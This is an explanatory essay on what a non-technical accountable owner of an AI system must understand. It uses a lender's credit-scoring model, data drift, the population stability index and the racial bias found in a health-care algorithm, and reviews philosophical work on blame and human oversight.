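# How much technical understanding does a person need to be accountable for an AI system?

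## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI system?

Organisations increasingly name one person to answer for each AI system they use, and lawmakers and regulators increasingly expect them to. People who work on the subject disagree about what that person has to understand. Some hold that a person who cannot understand how the system fails is accountable in name only. Others hold that oversight can rest on agreed limits, independent tests and written records, and that the accountable person can leave the technical detail to specialists.

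In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Houlihan (2026) advises companies to link each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence for its approval. The owner's duties, and who they are owed to, depend on what accountability means.

Much of the academic writing on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a political scientist who was writing about European officials. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.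 The actor gives the account after the fact, but people who expect to give one often behave differently beforehand.

Bovens requires all of these parts. A company that publishes its model's error rates is transparent, but publication alone does not make it accountable in his sense, because no particular body has to examine the figures or can demand an explanation of them. A meeting where a manager explains herself is not enough either if she cannot face consequences. Bovens includes formal consequences, such as fines and disciplinary measures, and informal ones, such as the collapse of an official's public image. They have to be possible, but nobody has to impose them.

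This definition does not require the actor to be an expert. A board can summon, question and dismiss a manager who knows no statistics. But she must explain and justify her conduct, and "the vendor told me it was fine" is a weak explanation. Part of the disagreement also comes from a looser sense of the word. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement just described, from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an official who acts openly and fairly. A critic who calls an uninformed owner "accountable in name only" may mean that the mechanism is defective because no forum can get useful answers from her, or that she lacks the virtue because she has not taken her duty seriously.

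*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compares being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to make someone a director, and expertise alone is not enough. But institutions choose people they expect to be capable of the role, and the two sides disagree about how much capability institutions should expect.

### A lender and its credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender that makes personal loans buys a model from a vendor to score how likely each applicant is to repay. Loan officers use the score to decide whether to approve a loan. The lender has named its head of lending as the model's accountable owner, so she answers for it and decides whether to continue, restrict or stop its use, or escalate the matter. She has spent her career in credit and has never built a model. A monthly report then shows that more of the recently approved borrowers have missed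 payments than the scores implied. The vendor's staff tell her that the model is working normally, and she has to decide whether to keep it running.

A few technical terms come up in any decision of this kind. Training data are the past cases from which developers derive a model, here old loans with a record of who repaid. If those loans included few self-employed borrowers, the model's scores for self-employed applicants are based on little evidence. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data imply, that makes a model less reliable than when its developers tested it. If living costs rise, a salary that used to cover the repayments may no longer do so. A vendor's update is not drift, because it changes the model itself. A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as giving scores that are too high to people with debts at other lenders.

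Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise, or halting the system until they have looked at it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a loan officer trusts a high score but has a payslip that contradicts the income on the form. The missed payments in the report could come from drift, a gap in the training data, careless loan officers or chance, and the head of lending would respond differently to each.

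### Liability, blame and control

Whatever she decides, a court may never become involved. Courts are one of five kinds of forum that Bovens lists for public bodies; the others are political forums (such as parliaments), auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups and clients. A head of lending can lose her job over a model that broke no law. A court can also order the lender to compensate applicants without anyone questioning her, since legal forums often pursue the organisation as a whole rather than work out which person did what. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on applications of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and complain that the field treats accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. They describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof".

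*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes answerability from moral blame. An answerable person is obliged to give her reasons, while a blameworthy person is a fitting target of resentment or indignation. Someone who is answerable can avoid blame by offering a justification or an excuse. The head of lending has a justification if she kept the model on because validators had just tested it and found the errors small, since her conduct was then not faulty. She has an excuse if she should have switched it off but the vendor had hidden a change from her. In that case she was at fault but is not to blame.

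Ignorance is the excuse that matters most for a non-technical owner. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that people who do not understand a system may still be responsible for it if their organisation had a duty to learn what was needed or to find someone who knew. By that reasoning, the head of lending can be excused for not understanding the report only if nobody could reasonably have expected her or the lender to find out what it meant.

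Accountability does not imply control over the outcome either. The head of lending cannot make borrowers repay, and she did not choose the training data. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) consider this normal for AI agents, which carry out tasks without a prompt at each step. The agents' actions arise from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that no single actor fully controls. Medsker and Virmani do not think this excuses anyone, because people set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. They object to the word "autonomous" because it draws attention away from those choices.

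An owner needs power over her own decision. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, distinguishes authority, which is permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, which is the obligation to give an account to people who can question it. An owner may have the obligation without the permission. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility, where a person answers for the system on paper but cannot intervene in it. They drew their categories from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Only three interview passages concerned nominal responsibility, compared with 47 on how accountability is spread within and between organisations, but they warn that such counts do not measure how common a problem is.

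### Who decides what

The head of lending makes one decision in a longer chain.

| Role | In the lender's case | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The vendor's management | Which uses to sell the model for, what customers may see of its code and data, when to issue updates |
| Developer | The vendor's data scientists | Which past loans to train on, which method to use, which tests to run |
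| Overseer | Loan officers | Whether to accept or override the score on each application |
| Accountable owner | The head of lending | Whether to continue, restrict, stop or escalate the model |
| Independent validator | Qualified testers who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval | Whether the evidence supports the model's use, and within what limits |
| Board | The lender's directors | How much risk from models the lender will accept, and whether its managers have handled that risk properly |
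| Regulator | The financial supervisor | Whether the lender's controls are adequate, and what to demand if they are not |

Firms and regulators label these posts differently. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will apply from May 2027, a "model owner" coordinates a model's development, deployment and monitoring. The owner may be a unit, and may also be the developer or the user. A "model approver", often part of a higher-level body such as a risk committee, has the authority to approve a model. The lender's head of lending has more responsibility than a model owner under E-23, because she is a single named person and can stop the model.

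After collecting public comments on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers and deployers should both be accountable. Developers have privileged knowledge of what they built, but a system's effects depend on where and how people use it. The agency therefore wanted developers to tell deployers the system's intended uses, and deployers to report back what happened.

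US bank regulators acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it has bought. They still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor's model, including its design, development data and performance, and to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. Those who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI and AI agents, but it covers models such as conventional credit-scoring models.

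At the far end, some bodies can overrule everyone else. In a healthcare example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies the authority to order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw certification when a safety problem is beyond the organisation's control. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), suffering harm through blameworthy action is also almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. For the lender, the forum could include applicants it wrongly refused.

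With so many people involved, a forum may struggle to find out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and one traditional solution is for the person at the top to answer for everybody below. Naming an accountable owner for an AI system applies the same remedy and gives the board or the regulator someone to contact. Bovens finds that such arrangements raise moral objections at the stage of judgement, because the punishment may bear little relation to what the person at the top contributed. He considers it fairer to judge individuals by their own part in the conduct, although this is slower and requires a record of who decided what.

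*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a "responsibility map" for automated laboratories. Before deployment, the institution writes down who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend the system, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates failures and who is accountable. A lender could draw up much the same list for its model.

Even with a clear map, knowledge may not reach the person who needs it. Hill describes a decision in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the assumptions and doubts in the original assessment can be lost along the way. At the lender, the head of lending might never see a validator's remark that nobody had tested the model on self-employed applicants.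 Hill offers this as a theory and has not measured how often it happens.

### The positions to test

Three questions about the head of lending need separate answers. Would it be fair to blame her if the model harms applicants or loses money? Can she decide well whether to keep it running? Can she explain the decision afterwards to her board or a regulator? She might decide well by following a rule she could not defend under questioning. She might also use a specialist's briefing to give a polished account of a bad decision. And she might deserve blame for never having asked about the model, even if asking would have changed nothing.

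The strictest position is that the owner herself must understand drift, training data and failure modes well enough to question specialists and judge their answers, though she need not be able to build the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* comes close to this view. It warns that a nominal human approver can create an illusion of accountability, and says the human must have adequate information, time, authority and competence. If this position is right, the lender has either appointed the wrong person or needs to train her. The position would be much weaker if owners with this understanding made no better decisions than owners without it who had the same advisers.

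A more moderate position is that someone in the chain needs the fluency, but not necessarily the owner. The head of lending may depend on a validator or risk officer who understands the model, as long as that person takes part in the decision. Zhu and colleagues lean this way. They hold that accountability requires understanding appropriate to the assigned responsibility, access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond, but that no individual needs to understand everything. Whether this works depends largely on whether an owner without fluency can tell a good adviser from a bad one.

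The remaining position is that process-based oversight is enough. It relies on set triggers, independent checks, records and stop rules instead of the owner's own expertise. The lender would decide in advance what rates of missed payments would lead it to restrict the model or stop using it, and the head of lending would apply those rules and record that she had done so. Hill gives this position some support, arguing that an executive can be well placed to authorise the use of an opaque system if she can still use the validation evidence, the known limitations and the uncertainties when she decides. Process-based oversight also needs specialists to write the triggers and run the checks, so it overlaps with the moderate position. The two differ on whether someone who understands the model must have a say in the particular decision, which matters most when the model fails in a way that nobody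 foresaw when writing the rules.

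## What would the owner have to know to decide when to escalate?

The head of lending sees in her monthly report that missed payments are rising, but the vendor assures her that the model is working normally. Both the report and the assurance may be accurate, because the vendor's staff may be measuring something other than payments. Whether she escalates in time depends partly on knowing which faults show up in which figures, and how soon.

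### Three ways the data can change

A scoring model links inputs, such as income and existing debts, to an outcome, here default. Lenders usually treat a borrower as in default after three missed payments within twelve months. Drift can affect the inputs, the outcome or the link between them.

The inputs change when different people apply. If the lender starts advertising to students, more applicants will have short credit histories. Statisticians call this covariate shift if a person with a given income and history is still as likely to repay as before. The scores may then stay accurate, provided the training data included enough people like the new applicants.

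The outcome can also become more or less common. This is called label shift or prior probability shift. In its pure form, more borrowers default, but they have the same kinds of income and debts as earlier defaulters. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the example of pneumonia, which may spread in winter while its signs stay the same.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, when rents rise, the same salary no longer covers the repayments. A borrower's application form looks the same as one from two years ago, but the borrower is more likely to default.

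If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, then P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). Covariate shift changes P(X), concept shift changes P(Y | X), and label shift generally changes both.

Real cases are harder to classify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because an old rule for turning income into a credit rating slowly stops working. But if a given salary no longer indicates the same ability to repay, the relation between income and repayment has changed too. Usage also varies: *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, while other authors use it only for a change in the relation between them. A vendor who reports "no concept drift" could mean either, so the head of lending would have to ask which.

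### What a monitor can detect before outcomes arrive

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain why lenders find out late. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, it expects five defaults over the next year, and it can compare that figure with the real one only when the year is over. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months.

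Until then, a monitor has only the inputs and the scores. These are enough to detect a change in the inputs, but not a change in the relation if the inputs stay the same. Any figure computed from application forms depends only on the forms, so the same mix of forms gives the same figure whatever the borrowers do afterwards. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank company shares. When only the relation changes, no summary of a model's own predicted errors detects the change better than chance. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), without outcomes, analysts cannot estimate how much accuracy a model has lost on new data unless they make further assumptions about what has changed.

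Label shift is an intermediate case, because one such assumption makes it measurable. Suppose the lender's model marks 60% of eventual defaulters and 10% of repayers as high-risk. At a default rate of 4%, it marks 12% of applicants (0.6 × 4% + 0.1 × 96%). If it now marks 15%, and defaulters and repayers each look as they did before, the default rate must have risen to 10%, since 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 15%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* develops a method of this kind for settings where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In lending, inputs such as low income and heavy debts help cause default, so the assumption is harder to defend.

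| What changes | Example at the lender | Can a monitor detect it before outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More applicants have short credit histories | Yes, but it cannot establish whether the scores have become less accurate |
| How common default is | More people default, with the same kinds of income and debts as earlier defaulters | Partly: analysts can estimate the rise if defaulters and repayers each look as before |
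| The relation between inputs and default | Higher rents leave people on the same salary less able to repay | No, if the inputs stay the same |

Researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictions of several models and treats growing disagreement as a sign that a shift is harmful. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests generating stand-in outcomes from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models. Both approaches can give earlier warnings, but neither can fully replace real outcomes, because models built on the same old loans can all go wrong together when rents rise.

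### The stability index at the lender

Banks commonly watch for drift with the population stability index, which du Pisanie and colleagues describe as the most widely used measure of its kind. It compares the share of applicants in each score band at training, e, with the share now, a, and adds the results across the bands:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

A band adds nothing to the total if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. By convention, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

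Suppose the vendor set five score bands so that each held 20% of applicants when the model was trained. The bands now hold 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25%, from riskiest to safest.

| Score band | Share at training (e) | Share now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
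| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0296 |

The index is about 0.03, well under the usual warning level of 0.1. Vendor staff who rely on it have some basis for telling the head of lending that the model is working normally. The change in scores even looks like good news, since more applicants now score as safe.

Meanwhile, the default rate in the safest band has doubled from 2% to 4%. That band holds 25,000 of the lender's 100,000 loans, so 1,000 of them will default instead of 500. The index cannot show the increase because its formula uses only the share of applicants in each band. It would still be 0.03 if every borrower in the safest band defaulted. The final count of defaults also arrives a year late. If the 100,000 loans are one year's lending and the head of lending waits for that count, she will have approved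 another year's loans on the same scores.

The warning level has a weak basis. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the index value expected from chance alone depends on the number of customers and the number of bands, but the customary levels ignore both. With 100,000 loans in five bands, chance would seldom push the index above 0.0001, so a value of 0.03 reflects a real change in who is borrowing. Statistical significance is a poor guide too. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test finds the change significant, with a p-value of 0.15%. They expect most practitioners would ignore so small a change.

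The index can also raise false alarms. Suppose a scorecard treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new credit company checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everybody gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. Changes in two inputs can also hide a real shift by offsetting each other, so average predicted risk stays level while the customers being scored change considerably.

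Solozobov tested monitors of this type on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. The test used a simple model trained on loans from 2008, with four monitors tracking its inputs, scores and confidence in each year up to 2018. The monitors responded when Solozobov added noise to borrowers' financial details, but their readings did not change when Solozobov left the inputs alone and reversed up to a quarter of the recorded outcomes. This result was certain in advance because the monitors never used the outcomes, so it illustrates the limit but doesn't test it.

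The unaltered loans are more informative. All four monitors had passed their alarm levels by 2012 and stayed above them through 2018, while the yearly default rate rose from 16% to 25%. An alarm that is always on doesn't help an owner decide when to act. Between 2013 and 2015, the stability index for the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.62, although defaults rose from 16% to 20%. Few lenders would keep a model for ten years without refreshing it, so the test probably exaggerates how often alarms stay on. It still gives an owner good reason not to treat a falling index as a sign of falling risk.

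The head of lending has better evidence than the index, because missed payments begin to appear months before a loan counts as a default. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual for examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes a simple check in which examiners compare the rate of missed payments in each score band and expect it to rise as the scores get riskier. But this tests only whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. If the default rate in the safest band has doubled from 2% to 4% and the rate in the next band is 5%, the lender still passes. She also needs to compare each band's rate with the rate the model predicted, which is called checking calibration.

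The manual also recommends benchmarking, which means comparing the model's results with another source, such as a credit bureau's score. The lender can do this before outcomes are known, but a difference does not prove that the lender's model is wrong.

### Faults in the training data

Some faults are present in a model from the start. The stability index measures distance from the training data, so it cannot be used to detect whether those data were wrong. A well-documented case comes from American health care in the 2010s.

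*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the academic hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to offer the care to other patients above the 55th percentile. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the researchers linked the algorithm's inputs and scores to later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

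Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

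The algorithm's developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict the cost of care as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, about $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in it. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even when it predicted costs accurately, although it did not use race as an input.

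An ordinary accuracy check would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the scores predicted cost about equally well for both. The Society of Actuaries had also measured accuracy by how well cost was predicted when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. A hospital executive who asked whether independent experts had tested the product would have been reassured.

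Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

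*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* interprets the case as gaps in knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost measure, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is plausible, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure what any of these people knew. The list also leaves out the person accountable for using the product, who could have asked exactly what the algorithm predicted and whether that was what the hospital cared about. Asking these questions takes no statistical training, although measuring the bias took researchers with access to medical records.

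The lender's model has similar weak points. If the vendor defined default over twelve months, a borrower who stops paying in month 18 counts as a success. The vendor also has repayment data only for applicants who received loans. Developers often fill this gap with assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the FDIC manual calls reject inferencing. The manual also warns banks against using models developed only on lower-risk borrowers to score higher-risk ones. The head of lending could ask about these points before the lender uses the model to make its first loan.

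### Language models and agents from a vendor

Suppose the lender also buys a language model that reads bank statements and summarises each applicant's income, and later an agent that requests missing documents and files the application. The kinds of drift described above can still occur, but three other problems become more serious.

The owner would have to know that the model can change without notice. The vendor usually runs it on its own servers and can replace it without anything changing at the lender. The lender's earlier tests then apply to a system it no longer uses. Credit and pricing models can have the same problem. Burning Cost, an insurance-pricing blog that promotes its own monitoring tools, reports that in January 2026 Sheldon Mills of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked what the regulator can expect of a manager whose model contains parts the firm did not build and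 updates on a schedule the firm did not approve.

Vendors also seldom disclose in detail what a language model was trained on. The head of lending can ask how many self-employed borrowers were among the past loans used to train a credit model, but she may get no useful answer to a similar question about a language model. She also cannot rule out that the training data included the vendor's published test questions, which would inflate the results.

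A language model's errors can also depend on wording. A credit-scoring model receives income as a number, but a language model may receive "about thirty thousand, more in the summer", and its summary may change if the applicant words the same facts differently. There is no direct equivalent of a score-band stability index for errors like these.

The lender can keep a fixed set of old applications, perhaps 200, for which staff have already worked out the correct income, and run it through the model every week with some of the files reworded. If the answers change over a weekend when the vendor announced nothing, the head of lending has a reason to escalate. Her staff can check these answers the same day because the correct income is in the documents, whereas with the credit model they have to wait a year.

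The fixed set covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include. A language model can also give different answers to the same file on different runs, so staff need to repeat each test before they treat a change as real. An agent needs further checks, because it can send one customer's documents to another and still produce a correct application. The lender would have to log and review the agent's actions as well as its results.

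### Four grades of understanding

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. The framework's steps suggest four levels of knowledge that an owner might reach: recognising a warning, questioning it, diagnosing the cause and repairing the system. The framework itself does not rank levels of knowledge.

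To recognise the warning, the head of lending has to notice that borrowers in the safest band are missing payments at about twice the expected rate. She needs figures for each band, since 500 extra defaults add only half a percentage point to the default rate across all 100,000 loans. Her loan officers are unlikely to notice the pattern because they deal with one applicant at a time. The clinicians in *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly saw a sepsis model's alerts patient by patient and could not judge its overall accuracy.

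Questioning the vendor takes more knowledge. When the vendor says the model is working normally, she has to ask what evidence supports this. If the vendor cites a stability index of 0.03, she has to know that the index contains no information about payments and so does not address her concern. She should also ask how many loans her own figures cover. With 100 loans and an expected default rate of 2%, four or more defaults would occur by chance about one time in seven. But chance cannot plausibly explain 1,000 defaults when the lender expected 500. She might also ask whether the vendor has updated the model, and whether the report compares loans of the same age, since older loans have had more time to default.

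Diagnosing the problem is a specialist's job. An analyst at the lender could start from the fact that the safest band has grown while its default rate has doubled. Pure label shift does not fit, because a general rise in defaults would have moved applicants towards the riskier bands. A change in who applies would not by itself double the default rate within a band if the scores were accurate for the new applicants. The analyst would therefore suspect that the relation between inputs and default had changed, or that the training data covered some group badly. To tell which, she would check whether the extra defaults are spread across all borrowers or concentrated in one group, such as the self-employed. She would also look at loans where officers had overridden the score or entered the wrong income, in case the staff were at fault.

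Repair means retraining, recalibrating or replacing the model, and the vendor does much of that work if the model was purchased. The lender can change some things itself, such as the minimum score for a loan.

In this example, the owner needs the first two grades to decide when to escalate. Escalating hands the diagnosis to people who can make it, and if she waited until she understood the cause, she would be approving loans in the meantime. She can also restrict the model before anyone has found the fault. About 24 borrowers in the safest band still repay for each one who defaults, so stopping all lending to them would be excessive, but she could have officers verify every income in that band. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a similar hospital example, in which a clinical lead suspends an AI system for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor, without having to retrain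 anything.

The owner has to question the answers she gets as well as notice the problem. An owner who noticed the missed payments but accepted the index as an answer would have kept the model running. She also has to ask questions after she escalates. If the analyst proposes raising the minimum score, the change will help only if the scores still rank borrowers correctly, so the head of lending has to know to ask for the default rate in every score band before she agrees.

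The credit model is also a fairly easy case for her, because anyone who has spent a career in lending knows what missed payments mean. With the model that reads bank statements, the first sign of trouble might be that it starts to report different incomes when test files are reworded. She would recognise that as a warning only if someone had explained the test to her beforehand.

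## Why might accountability without understanding be empty?

The head of lending has to recognise a warning and question the answers she gets. If she could do neither, the lender would still have a name on its list of accountable owners, but some people would call the arrangement empty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to give reasons for it.
2. Reasons for running or stopping an AI system refer to how it may fail.
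3. Someone who cannot grasp how it may fail can only repeat other people's reasons.
4. So that person's accountability is nominal.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from Bovens's definition of accountability, since an owner who has to explain and justify her conduct needs reasons to offer. The premise does not hold for blame, because people can resent an owner who has no explanation, and may resent her more for that. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn, Andreas Matthias also separates blame from being able to explain oneself.

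The premise also requires less than it seems to, because nothing so far shows that a person's reasons have to be technical. If the head of lending kept the model on because the validators tested it in March and found the errors small, that is a reason of her own.

The second premise has to supply that requirement, but it is too broad. An owner can stop a system because it costs too much or because the law has changed. She can also keep it running because defaults have matched the predictions for three years, with no idea how it might go wrong. But past results support that decision only while conditions stay much the same. After a warning, she has to judge how serious the fault is, who it affects and whether it will get worse. The premise is sound if it covers only decisions to continue despite a warning.

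Even then, her reasons can be in plain language. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow and the husky photographs did not. An owner who knew only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to doubt its answer for a husky in the snow. She could have learned when not to rely on the system from one sentence about the snow, without any account of how the system worked.

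The third premise depends on the word "only". Suppose the head of lending keeps the credit model running and tells her board that the stability index was 0.03. A director asks whether the index takes account of missed payments. If she cannot answer, she has been passing on the vendor's reason, and the board would learn more by calling the vendor. She could have asked the vendor the same question beforehand without being able to calculate the index. The premise is therefore true of an owner with no understanding, but many owners will know more than that and less than a specialist.

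Relying on other people's work does not make a role nominal either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it. If one of the engineers, inspectors or mechanics he depends on did the job badly, that person may be responsible for an accident instead of him. The pilot repeats the inspectors' findings when he declares the aircraft fit to fly, but he knows what they were looking for. An owner who relies on experts whose work she cannot check is in a weaker position.

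Accountability without understanding is therefore only partly empty. An owner who doesn't understand the model can still be accountable in Bovens's sense, and she has real power because she can switch it off. But her explanations are of little use to the board, which could get the same information from someone else.

### What a person must know to deserve blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praising or blaming someone for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and must have been aware of certain things. The second is often called the knowledge condition. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch,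 he seems to have an excuse. The entry lists four kinds of awareness that may matter, and each has a counterpart at the lender.

| The person is aware of | John | The head of lending |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The button starts the treadmill, and Mary is on it | Leaving the model on means approving loans on scores that understate the risk |
| Its moral significance | Starting the treadmill will hurt Mary, or hurting her is wrong | People will take on debts they cannot repay |
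| Its consequences | Mary, or at least someone, may get injured | More borrowers will default |
| The alternatives | He could leave the button alone | She could restrict the model or have officers verify incomes |

Philosophers dispute most of the details. Some think the person need not believe an alternative was open to her. Many think knowledge in the strict sense is unnecessary. In one example, a man poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a notorious liar. He has no good grounds for believing it is arsenic, so he does not know that it is, but he seems just as much to blame as if he had known.

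The dispute over consequences matters most for a non-technical owner. If blame requires her to have foreseen the exact kind of harm, an owner with a vague understanding will often escape it. If a general belief that someone might suffer harm is enough, she is open to blame if she suspects the scores are wrong for some borrowers and does nothing. Either way, she needs to be aware of facts about borrowers and loans, and can leave the model's internal workings to others.

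Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply similar ideas to people who oversee AI systems. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four requirements:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
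- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

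Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three requirements, so they treat effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They are describing the person who supervises a system in use, but an accountable owner who decides whether to stop a system needs to meet the same four requirements.

On this account, an owner who lacks epistemic access is neither effective at reducing the risk nor morally responsible for reducing it, so naming her would fill the post without giving the lender a responsible person. This is the best support for calling her accountability empty, but the account does not require her to have much technical knowledge. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge. They accept that an overseer may be unsure or ignorant about parts of her situation if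 she knows enough to fulfill the role's purpose.

They also leave competence out of the definition, though they think a competent person is more likely to gain and keep the necessary knowledge, and someone without competence is unlikely to be effective. A non-technical owner with a good briefing could therefore have epistemic access that a data scientist who never saw the monthly report would lack.

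### When knowledge and responsibility separate

Matthias argues that nobody can know enough about some machines to be accountable for them. On his account, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who starts the machine accepts responsibility for the behavior the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for any other behavior. A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement.

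One of Matthias's examples is a Mars vehicle that records how difficult each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator didn't command it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over such events to be fairly held responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

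If he is right, technical training would not help the owner of such a machine, because nobody can predict its behaviour. But he sets a high standard for prediction. In a footnote he considers the statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and rejects it as an answer to the question of responsibility because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. An owner can be accountable without a guarantee about each case. The head of lending cannot tell which borrowers will default, but she can know how many defaults to expect in each score band and what she will do if there are more. Her credit model also stays fixed between the vendor's updates, so Matthias's argument applies only partly to it.

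Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more hopeful, and set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control of a system. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The wolf classifier fails this condition because it responds to snow. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly praise or blame them for those effects.

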